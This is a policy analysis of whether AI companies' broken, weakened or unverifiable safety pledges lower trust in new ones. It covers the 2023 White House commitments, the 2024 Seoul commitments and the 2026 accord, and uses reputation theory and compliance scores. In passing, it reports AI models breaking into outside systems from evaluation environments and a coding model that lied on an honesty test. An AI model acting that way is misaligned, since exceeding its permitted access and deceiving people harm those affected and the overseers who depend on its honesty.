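# Whether Prior Failed Commitments Reduce Receptivity to New AI Safety Commitments

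## What counts as a failed commitment and as receptivity

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have publicly promised several times to test those models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report on their risks. These promises are voluntary commitments, or pledges, which a company or industry makes without being legally required to. Much of the world's AI policy has so far relied on them.

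On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a new pledge at the White House, the Accord on Super Intelligence. All of these companies except xAI had already signed White House commitments in 2023 and, as far as outsiders could tell, had kept them only in part. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found public evidence for an average of 53% of the actions that sixteen signatories had promised. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were already taking some of the new accord's steps in some form, or had committed to them before.

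Receptivity is the willingness to believe, support, adopt or take part in a new commitment, standard or audit. Here it refers to the people who are supposed to rely on the commitment or carry it out. Signatures on a pledge don't show how receptive these people are, because the signatories are the ones making the promise. Receptivity may well fall after repeated disappointments, though not necessarily for everyone or for every kind of safeguard.

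### The main commitments since 2023

Most of these pledges concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They often involve safety frameworks and independent audits. A safety framework is a company's published document stating which model capabilities require which safeguards. In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether a company does what it says.

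- July 2023, White House commitments: seven companies made eight promises on testing, security and public trust; eight more companies joined that September and Apple in July 2024.
- May 2024, Frontier AI Safety Commitments: sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records, and promised, in the summary of the law firm Freshfields, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds of their own.
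- By early 2025, company safety frameworks: developers that had not yet published one were to do so before the next summit, in France.
- September 2026, White House accord: six companies undertook to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the whole, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported.

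None of the four is a binding rule, meaning a legal requirement with a penalty for breach. They are closer to self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules, although governments convened three of them and gave them some authority.

### How a commitment fails

The clearest kind of failed commitment is a broken pledge, where a company does not do what it said it would when the occasion arises. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* makes this charge about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google opened to the public on 25 March 2025. At Seoul, Google had agreed to explain how, if at all, outside bodies such as governments took part in assessing its models. Its first safety report for the model appeared on 16 April and did not mention external testing, and a later version referred to outside testers without naming them. PauseAI is a campaign group, and Google had a partial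 answer to the complaint that the report was late, since its head of product said the March release was "experimental". PauseAI itself distinguishes a breach of the commitment's letter (the missing explanation about governments) from a breach of its spirit (the late report). People can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether either was a breach.

A company can also weaken a pledge by rewriting it before a situation arises in which it would bind. The Seoul terms allow this because each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk and can move them. In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its safety framework by giving itself the option to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A company that does this hasn't broken a promise, but the public may not see the difference.

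Other pledges lapse, meaning that no one withdraws them but no one acts on them or asks about them either. The 2023 White House commitments were at risk of this from the start, because the companies said they would follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called them "an important bridge to government action". The next administration rescinded the executive order on AI that was meant to carry out part of that action. The pledges formally remained in place, but Wang and colleagues point out that no one had ever created a mechanism to monitor them.

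That missing mechanism leads to the fourth kind of failure, the unverifiable pledge, where outsiders cannot check whether the company keeps its word. One of the 2023 promises was to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want to copy. Wang and colleagues gave eleven of the sixteen companies a score of zero on this promise because they found no public documents sufficient to show that the companies kept it. A company that scored zero may still have excellent security and sound reasons for not describing it. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence.

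A programme can also count as a failed commitment. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The scheme had missed its aim, at least for the time being, regardless of which company was to blame. In the broad sense, then, a failed commitment is either a pledge that a company broke, weakened before it applied, let lapse or never made checkable, or a programme that did not achieve what its founders set out to do.

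The differences affect receptivity because they determine what an audience hears about. A breach has a date and someone responsible, so a newspaper can report it. A pledge that nobody can check produces no event to report, and people feel only a vague suspicion or don't react. Even specialists find it hard to judge whether companies have kept their pledges. When two members of the Wang team each scored the companies on 480 separate points, they initially agreed on 363, about three quarters, and the team attributed much of the disagreement to the pledges' loose wording. A citizen with ten minutes to spare is unlikely to do better. Only failures that people believe happened can affect their view of the next pledge. A false report of a breach could therefore do as much damage as a true one, and a real breach does none until it becomes known.

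Loss of trust may also spread from the party that failed to others in its group, or from one kind of promise to another. This is called spillover. For example, xAI did not sign the 2023 pledges, so if a reader distrusts its signature on the 2026 accord because of what other companies did with those pledges, that is spillover. If she distrusts OpenAI's signature for the same reason, she may just be judging OpenAI on its own record, since it signed in 2023.

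### Whose receptivity, and to what

The most important audiences are regulators (with the legislators who give them their powers), employees of AI companies, and the public. They differ in what they know and how they can act on it. An employee who has watched a safety programme decline from inside the company may develop change cynicism, the belief, learned from past failures, that a new programme will also fail or is insincere. A member of the public has probably never read a pledge. A regulator may strongly doubt a pledge and still welcome it because no other tool is available.

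For each of these audiences there are at least four outcomes to keep apart.

| Audience | Belief in the pledge | Support for it | Joining it | Demand for law instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and legislators | expect companies to comply | endorse it, or cite it as progress | lend staff or facilities for testing | draft or vote for a binding rule |
| Employees | expect their own managers to keep it | defend it to colleagues | carry out the work, report problems | call publicly for regulation |
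| The public | trust the company's word | approve of it in a survey | seldom have the chance | favour legislation, or vote for it |

Companies are another audience that can join new commitments, but their behaviour is hard to interpret. Microsoft and Amazon both signed the July 2023 commitments. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the September 2026 White House meeting but did not sign. This could be because they were disappointed with earlier pledges, disliked the terms, or wanted to see what the others did before deciding.

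The outcomes can also move in opposite directions within one person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a company would carry out a given safety test with a probability of 30% if it had promised nothing, 70% if it had made a pledge, and 90% if a law required an audit. In her view, the pledge adds 40 percentage points and a law would add another 20. Then she learns that the company broke its last pledge. She lowers her estimate to 40% under a pledge and, because she is a little warier in general, to 85% under a law. The pledge now adds only 10 points, and a law would add another 45. She believes the company less than before and wants an audit law more. A survey that asked her only whether she supports "AI safety measures" would miss both changes.

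In this response, distrust of a new pledge turns into a wish for binding law. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, took this kind of position on the 2026 accord when he told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. In the opposite effect, pre-emption by pledge, a voluntary commitment lowers demand for a binding rule. This presumably works best on people who believe the pledge, so failures that destroy their belief may remove an obstacle to legislation. But someone who concludes that companies will get round any rule, or that the state will not enforce one, may give up on both pledges and laws.

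People may want audits that the law requires but dismiss those a company commissions under a pledge. They may also like the idea of an audit but doubt the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomed the accord's provision for outside assessment but objected that its text does not define who may carry one out. She describes a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to examine a narrow part of them and then issues a favourable report. Her own firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in strict entry requirements for auditors, but the distinction between supporting audits and trusting auditors does not depend on her account. "Support for audits" means little unless we know who chooses the auditor and what follows from a bad result.

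### What a causal answer needs

Testing whether past failures reduce receptivity requires presenting the same new commitment to comparable people who differ only in what they know of those failures. Let Y(1) be a person's support for the new commitment when she knows of an earlier failure, and Y(0) her support when she does not. The effect of the knowledge on her is Y(1) − Y(0), and the quantity of interest is the average of that difference over everyone in the audience. Nobody can observe both values for one person at one time, so researchers estimate the average with an experiment. They divide a large group at random, tell one half about the failure, and compare the average support in each half. Random division makes the halves alike in everything else, apart from chance differences.

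In such an experiment, both groups of participants must read about the same pledge from the same company, or a difference in the terms could be mistaken for a difference in trust. The group that isn't told about the failure should read a passage about the same company that is similarly long and alarming. Otherwise, any difference between the groups may come from a reminder that AI is dangerous rather than from the broken promise. The researchers should also ask about belief, support and demand for law separately, for the reasons above.

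No known study has done this for a broken AI safety pledge and a later one. It would be difficult with two of the three audiences, regulators and laboratory employees, because they already know much of the record. Even with the public, an experiment of this design measures the effect of reading about a failure for a few minutes. That effect may be weaker than the effect of living through several failures, or stronger, because the text tells people about something they would never have noticed.

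Comparing public opinion before and after a failed commitment doesn't isolate the effect of the failure, because other events also change opinion. Suppose that 60% of the public supported voluntary AI pledges in one year and 45% did so three years later, after some well-known breaches (the figures are again invented). If AI accidents during those years would have lowered support by 15 points anyway, the breaches had no effect. If the accidents instead raised support by 10 points, by frightening people into welcoming any safeguard, the breaches lowered it by 25.

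This worry applies to the events of 2026, which gave people reasons for distrust that would hold even if every company had kept every pledge. In the months before the accord, according to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own. The models were also becoming more capable over the same period. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who was sceptical of relying on self-policing, cited the hacking incidents to Rugaber and colleagues and said the consequences would grow as the models improved.

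Official action is just as easy to misread. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that calls for regulation grew louder in 2026, but also that bank regulators had begun to act on the cyber risk from frontier AI months before the pact. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. That demand was a response to the threat from hackers, so it should not be counted as a reaction to broken promises.

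Comparing people who followed the news about broken pledges with people who did not also helps little, because those who followed it will have followed the news about the incidents too. In some cases, broken pledges and incidents cannot be separated even in principle. For example, Anthropic's models reached outside systems from evaluation environments, during the sort of testing that the company had promised in 2023 to carry out. One reader will think the company kept its pledge and had an accident in the process, while another will take the episode as proof that the promised safeguards were worthless and count it as one more failed commitment.

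## Why a broken promise may or may not weaken the next one

People who hear that a company has broken a promise can rarely see why. The company may never have meant to keep its word, or it may have tried and failed, and what to expect of its next promise depends on which is true. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard way of handling this uncertainty. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) surveys models in which a firm has a hidden type. For example, one type always makes a good product, while another does so only when that is profitable. Customers can't see the type, but they see some of what the firm does and revise their beliefs about it. The firm's reputation is what they currently believe about its type.

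### What one breach teaches

In an invented example, AI companies are either "keepers", which keep 90% of their pledges, or "shirkers", which keep 40%. A citizen thinks there is a 0.7 probability that a certain company is a keeper. Her expected compliance, the probability she gives to the company keeping its next pledge, is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

Now she reads that the company has broken a pledge. The probability that it was a keeper and would break the pledge was 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the probability that it was a shirker and would break it was 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the probability that the company is a keeper is now 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18) = 0.28. Her expected compliance falls to 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.4 = 0.54.

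A broken promise lowers trust most among people who hadn't made up their minds about the company. Trust in the next promise would fall from 0.50 to 0.42 for someone who gave the company a 20% chance of being a keeper, and from about 0.88 to 0.78 for someone who gave it 95%. A second breach would lower trust less than the first, taking the citizen from 0.54 to 0.43. So a researcher who tells people in 2026 about one more broken AI pledge may find little reaction because they had already heard of several.

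If our citizen hears of only 10% of breaches, a keeper gets through a pledge without bad news 99% of the time and a shirker 94% of the time, so she learns almost nothing from hearing of no breach. The compliance she expects rises only from 0.75 to about 0.76, even if the company has broken its word. An unnoticed failure therefore doesn't hurt the company's credibility, but keeping a pledge barely improves it. If every breach became public, hearing of none would raise her estimate to 0.82.

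Trust also recovers more slowly when breaches are hard to see. If the citizen could check every pledge, three kept in a row would more than restore her original opinion of the company. If she learns of only one breach in ten, she needs about 35 pledges in a row without hearing of a breach.

A shirker can't keep its breaches secret forever, though. By its twelfth pledge, the chance that at least one breach has become public is above one half. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove a related general result: when others observe a player's actions imperfectly, the player cannot indefinitely sustain a reputation for behaviour that isn't credible. But this result concerns the long run, and a pledge meant to last until legislation arrives may be obsolete by then.

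Real companies behave less predictably than the two types in the example. A shirker that wants something from its audience will keep its pledges for a while. *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) describes a game in which a defender faces a queue of possible challengers. Even a defender who would rather give in has reason to fight the early ones to look tough, and more reason the longer the queue. By the same logic, a pledge kept while a company still has many regulators and customers to win over is weak evidence of good faith. When Tingley and Walter ran the game in a laboratory at Princeton, players who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge it. People use past behaviour roughly as the theory predicts, although some players departed from it.

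How much the audience remembers also matters. In one model that Mailath and Samuelson describe, each customer sees only what the firm did in the previous period. A firm can then build a good reputation, exploit it and rebuild it. Customers know that opportunistic firms do this, but they keep buying as long as they think honest firms are common enough. An audience that remembers only the latest news could likewise keep accepting new pledges after earlier ones were broken.

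### From belief to choice

Suppose a legislator with the same beliefs as our citizen must choose between a new pledge from the company and a bill, and accepting the pledge would kill the bill. The bill would secure 80% compliance if it passed and nothing if it failed. If she thinks it will pass with probability 0.75, the bill is worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 to her. She would accept the pledge before the breach, when it is worth 0.75 to her, but refuse it afterward, when it is worth only 0.54.

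If the bill has an even chance of passing, it is worth 0.40. The breach lowers her trust by the same 21 points, but she still accepts the pledge.

Before the breach, she would hold out for the bill only if she put its chance of passing above about 94%. Afterwards, about 68% is enough. The breach changes the decision only of legislators whose estimate lies between those two figures, so the same news could turn one parliament against voluntary commitments while another keeps signing up to them. The exact figures depend on the harsh assumption that companies would do none of the promised work if the bill failed. If they would do 30% of it anyway, a bill with a 50% chance of passing is worth 0.55, and she narrowly prefers it to the distrusted pledge.

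### What keeps the damage narrow

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state has several reputations, because it keeps some kinds of treaty much more reliably than others and its partners would be foolish to ignore the difference. When they wrote, the United States was behind on its United Nations dues but had paid its NATO bills, and officials in each organisation planned around the record that concerned them. The discussion so far has instead assumed that the company has a single reputation, which any breach damages as a whole.

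Downs and Jones argue that a breach gives others reason to doubt a further agreement only if similar events make both agreements burdensome to keep and the state values the further agreement no more than the one it broke. When Haitian security forces turned American troops away from Port-au-Prince, an American policy maker lamented the damage to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones reply that German officials had no reason to worry about their own protection, since it would never have occurred to them that the United States valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally.

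By the same reasoning, an AI company that publishes a safety report late in order to beat a rival to market gives reason to doubt its other promises that would slow it down, such as a promise to hold back a model until testing is complete. It gives less reason to doubt a promise to protect model weights, which the company has commercial reasons to guard anyway. But a broken promise may cast doubt on a wider range of commitments in AI than it does among treaties. Downs and Jones expect a wide effect when one shock, such as a recession, makes many agreements more burdensome at once, and competition between developers plausibly does this to most safety pledges.

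Downs and Jones also admit that it is hard for an audience to track how reliably each kind of promise is kept and why, as their theory requires. Regulators might manage this, but most citizens can't. People also generalise more from a newcomer's failure. In Downs and Jones's example, you hire a teenager to build a website and he can't do it. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, you may decide that he is untrustworthy and drop your plan to let him look after your house. If you have known him since he was a child, you conclude that he is worse at programming than he thinks, and you still let him look after the house. Most of the public is similarly unfamiliar with AI companies, so one broken promise may make people doubt a company's other promises too.

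The teenager's story is also about blame. Downs and Jones report the view of Abram and Antonia Chayes, writers on treaty compliance, that most treaty violations are not calculated but result from ambiguous wording, a state's inability to comply, or changed circumstances. AI companies can offer the same excuses. A company may have misread a vague clause, discovered that nobody knew how to run the test it had promised, or met competition it hadn't foreseen. Downs and Jones warn that each of these causes is partly under the violator's control, so leniency invites more violations. The warning applies fairly strongly to companies that write their own safety frameworks and can choose how vague to make them.

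Psychologists similarly distinguish failures of competence from failures of integrity. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared apology with denial as ways of repairing trust after each. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, explained in a WashU release of the same title that trust is very hard to repair once people blame a breach on someone's lack of integrity, because they give the bad act more weight than any later show of repentance. Dirks was talking about individuals, and it is less clear whose integrity people have in mind when a company with thousands of employees breaks its word.

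Even if everyone blames a broken pledge on inability, it should lower belief in the next pledge if that one is just as hard to keep. Blame mostly determines how far the distrust spreads to other pledges. Changed circumstances are a more complicated excuse, because they make the whole record less informative. Mailath and Samuelson describe a regular customer who has a bad meal at a restaurant and thinks "perhaps something has changed". If a company can change, say under a new chief executive, both the pledges it broke and the pledges it kept are weaker evidence of what it will do next.

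People may also blame the pledge itself, because it had no deadline or nobody to check it, and may then welcome a better one. Suppose, in the invented example, that an independent audit would make a shirker keep 80% of its pledges and leave a keeper at 90%. The citizen would then put the chance that an audited pledge is kept at 87% before the breach and about 83% after it. The breach lowers her estimate by 4 points for an audited pledge, compared with 21 for an unaudited one, so the improvement she expects from an audit rises from 12 points to 29.

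Some evidence suggests that people want pledges of this sort. In *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) asked 1,941 Swiss citizens about schemes combining firms' voluntary action with state control, either to cut carbon emissions linked to finance or to deal with pesticides. Support rose when a scheme included transparency, monitoring and new legislation if the voluntary action failed. A pledge with such a trigger no longer competes with the bill, which largely removes the legislator's dilemma. However, the experiment varied the schemes' design, not the firms' past conduct, so it can't show whether people wanted these features because of earlier failures.

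### What spreads the damage

Outsiders usually know little about any single company, so they judge it partly by what they know of its industry. Because of this group reputation, a newcomer can lose trust over breaches that happened before it existed. Suppose that our citizen gives two AI companies the same 0.75 before one of them breaks a pledge. If she thinks the companies' types are unrelated, the other company stays at 0.75. If she thinks they must be of the same type, because they compete under the same pressures, both fall to 0.54. If she finds both views equally likely, the other company ends up at about 0.65.

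Group reputation matters most where individual conduct is hard to see. The experiment in *Sustaining Group Reputation* created this condition by telling players only which group a partner came from. If each company had a complete record, nobody would need to judge it by what other companies did. A careful company therefore has a selfish reason to want credible audits, since they would let people tell it apart from its rivals.

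Change cynicism, which researchers have measured among employees, spreads distrust from one programme to the next inside an organisation. Cynical staff may even reinterpret good news. In the invented example, a kept pledge restores some trust because keepers keep their pledges more often than shirkers do. But if an employee believes that a shirker would also have kept this particular pledge, for show, the probability she assigns to working for a keeper stays at 0.28, however many such pledges the company keeps.

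Distrust can then sustain itself. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model in which a firm invests in quality only while its reputation is high. Once a bad signal destroys that reputation, customers stop expecting investment, so the firm gains nothing by investing and never recovers. In another of their models, customers who lose faith stop dealing with the firm, so they no longer see anything that might change their minds. Safety commitments also depend on the employees who carry them out, and if those employees expect a programme to fail and put little work into it, they make failure more likely.

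### From distrust to demand for law

Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, explains how distrust of voluntary action could turn into demand for law. He uses the model R = R(P(L), M(L)) from an earlier paper with Rudolph and Bernauer, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021). R is people's demand for a further government policy. It depends on P, how much good they expect from that policy, and M, what they think it would cost firms to do more than they do now. Both P and M depend on L, how much people think firms already do voluntarily.

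The more people think firms already do voluntarily, the less good they expect from a law and the more expensive they think each further step would be, so they want law less. If L falls, a law seems to have more to achieve and the next improvement looks cheaper, so R should rise. Pledges can pre-empt law by the same mechanism, since a convincing voluntary commitment raises L and lowers R.

Kolcava divides L into how effective voluntary measures seem and how credible they are. Since people can't check most corporate claims, he suggests that they ask whether keeping the promise would serve the firm's interest in profit. A broken AI safety pledge would probably lower both effectiveness and credibility in people's eyes, by showing that the promised work didn't happen and by reminding them that a company can lose its lead by working on safety.

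The chain can break in two places. People may dismiss the news because they distrust whoever reports it or have held firm views for years, in which case L does not change. Or L may fall while R stays the same, as largely happened when Kolcava told Swiss voters that firms' environmental claims were misleading. Another possibility is not treated separately in the model. The events that discredit companies may also discredit the state, if people ask why it relied on promises for so long. People will then expect less from a new law too, and P may not rise.

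A vote for a new law isn't always a sign of distrust either. Downs and Jones point out that states sometimes punish a violator in an area where they don't fear being cheated, simply to force it to change course. Legislators could likewise back a bill to punish a company whose next pledge they would still believe.

### Where the accounts disagree

All of these accounts lead us to expect that people who know a company broke a pledge will have less confidence in a nearly identical pledge from that company. They differ on how the breach affects confidence in other commitments.

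| Account | Same company, different kind of pledge | Another company, similar pledge | Same company, pledge with an independent audit | Demand for law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reputation per company | belief falls | no change | belief falls less | rises |
| Several reputations | little change | no change | belief falls less | rises for the kind of risk concerned |
| Failure blamed on inability | falls only if the pledge is as hard to keep | falls if the task is hard for everyone | belief falls, since an audit adds no ability | little change |
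| Failure as a lesson in design | no change if the pledge is well designed | falls if the pledge has the same flaw | little change | rises for laws that require audits |
| Group reputation | belief falls | belief falls | belief falls less | rises for the whole industry |
| Change cynicism | belief falls | no clear prediction | belief falls | may rise or fall |

The worked example also implies that receptivity should depend more on publicity than on actual compliance. People who were undecided about a company should react more than its admirers or critics. Known breaches should lead legislators to reject new pledges mainly when a bill has a fair chance of passing.

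A single survey can test Kolcava's model, which predicts that belief in voluntary action and demand for law move in opposite directions. If a broken pledge lowers belief in voluntary action but doesn't change demand for law, people have learned something about the company without concluding that the government should step in.

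## How far AI companies have kept their safety commitments

Outsiders have checked two sets of AI pledges in some detail: the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. In both cases the companies did part of what they promised and left much of the rest impossible to check. Companies have broken promises outright less often than they have kept them late, worded them vaguely or rewritten them, so how bad the record looks depends partly on whether those count as failures.

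### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House set out the eight commitments in three pages, without defining what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues therefore divided them into 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment, and tied each indicator to a passage of the original text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the passage required, and 0 otherwise. The team ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

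The study divided the promise to protect model weights, for example, into three indicators: secure storage, access only for staff who need it, and a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak the weights. Anthropic scored 1 on the insider programme because its safety framework mentions one. OpenAI scored 0 because the team found no such statement in its publications. The scoring table cites an article headed "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees" next to OpenAI's score. The headline suggests that the company was building something similar, but under the study's rules only OpenAI's own publications could earn the point. OpenAI met the other two indicators, so it scored 67% on weight security. Overall, it met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%.

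That was the highest score, while Apple's 13.3% was the lowest. The mean was 53.3% and the median 50%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. The early signatories had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues think a more likely explanation for the gap is that the early signatories' business practices were closer to the commitments. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done without any pledge.

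| Commitment | Average score | Companies at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws) | 35% | 6 |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Model weight security | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

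Wang and colleagues give two figures for weight security because they score Palantir in two ways. Their detailed table gives it full marks by default because, as far as they know, it does not build frontier models, but their text lists it among the companies at zero. A similar default inflates the result for watermarking, which means marking images and audio so that people can tell AI made them. Half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound, so they received full marks by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%, still the best result for any of the commitments.

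### What the scores leave open

The commitment on public reporting was the only one in which the companies promised to publish evidence, so a score of zero on it comes closest to showing a breach. OpenAI, for instance, lost a point because its report on the o1 model described various safety problems but did not fully describe the model's limitations.

Other zeros depend on how the scorer reads a vague promise. The companies promised to help citizens understand AI, but none earned the point. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but Wang and colleagues refused OpenAI the point because the fund's description covered what AI can do but not its nature, limits or impact. They were more lenient about the promise to protect children, giving Meta the point for working with two child protection organisations even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection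 of child sexual exploitation. Another team could defend the opposite decision in both cases.

The pledge also had a narrow scope. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then released, and the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The team scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, so some of the zeros may be for models the pledge didn't cover.

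High scores call for the same caution. All sixteen companies earned a point for reporting what their models can do, which they already have commercial reasons to advertise. All sixteen also earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because membership of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium was enough. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after a pledge, partly to show whether it led them to change anything. Without such reports, the study can't distinguish what companies did because of the pledge from what they would have done anyway.

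### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check because it was due by the February 2025 summit in France.

In September 2024, only four companies had a safety framework, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the smaller developer Magic, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). When the deadline came, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, judged that most of the sixteen signatories had not met every part of the pledge, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. By May 2025, twelve companies had a framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The number of signatories had meanwhile grown to twenty. Eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework in late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety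 Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Some signatories met the Seoul deadline with frameworks full of promises that can't be verified. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they concede may be natural in such a young field. They also found the wording too vague to predict what a company would do or to establish afterwards whether it had kept its word, which is a bigger problem for judging compliance than the low scores.

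A breach is easier to see when a framework sets a numerical limit. In August 2025, six months after the deadline, xAI replaced a draft that was largely placeholders with a fuller framework. In it, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher responds in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on a user's behalf. She writes for the Midas Project and is not neutral, but the threshold and the score are specific enough for others to check.

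Gallagher's other cases are harder to settle. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with "high" capability in cybersecurity. She reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods. Two outside analysts found no ambiguity, and no independent body existed to decide who was right.

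The same month, Google, which had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late the year before, released a much stronger version of its "Deep Think" mode. When asked for new risk evaluations, Google pointed to those of an older model, and later said it had run additional ones. A week after the release, it published documentation for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers from this that the improved mode had been running on that model all along. Google may have tested it thoroughly, but the public could not see the results at release, when they mattered.

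### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader and more recent assessment, but a less exact one. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 indicators in six areas, from model testing to whistleblower protection. They relied mostly on public documents and added a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

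| Company | Overall grade | Score | Signed at Seoul in May 2024 | Framework published by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | yes | yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | yes | yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | yes | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | no | no |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | no | no |
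| Mistral | F | 0.33 | yes | no |

More than a year after the deadline, Z.ai and Mistral had not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not have one either, but they had not signed the Seoul pledge, so their low grades don't reflect breaking it.

The grades measure general safety practice, including much that no company promised. Some of the criteria also favour companies that cooperate with the institute. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several of the panel's members share the institute's concern about advanced AI. It also reported Mistral's complaint that the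 method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, since their customers add their own safety controls.

In the index, the Future of Life Institute's main finding about promises was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. It also found that some now made their restraint depend on what competitors did. These findings depend less on the panel's outlook, because anyone can compare a company's old framework with its new one. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat in particular had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

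### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework. Gallagher describes it as a set of if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would put a matching safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. She considers it the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made.

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety framework, which dropped its promise to pause whenever it could not meet its own safety thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version replaced that promise with "recommendations for industry-wide safety" that Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Anthropic would now consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. The new version kept detailed definitions of risk and promises of outside review,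 and the institute's panel still gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the highest mark among the nine companies.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the change to TIME by saying that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher reports a less familiar reason from Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Kaplan's who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said a slowdown would have been so expensive that the old policy put great pressure on the company to declare its models incapable of anything dangerous. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. His argument is still serious, because a company can comply with a strict pledge on paper by skewing the measurements that would trigger it, and outsiders would probably never know.

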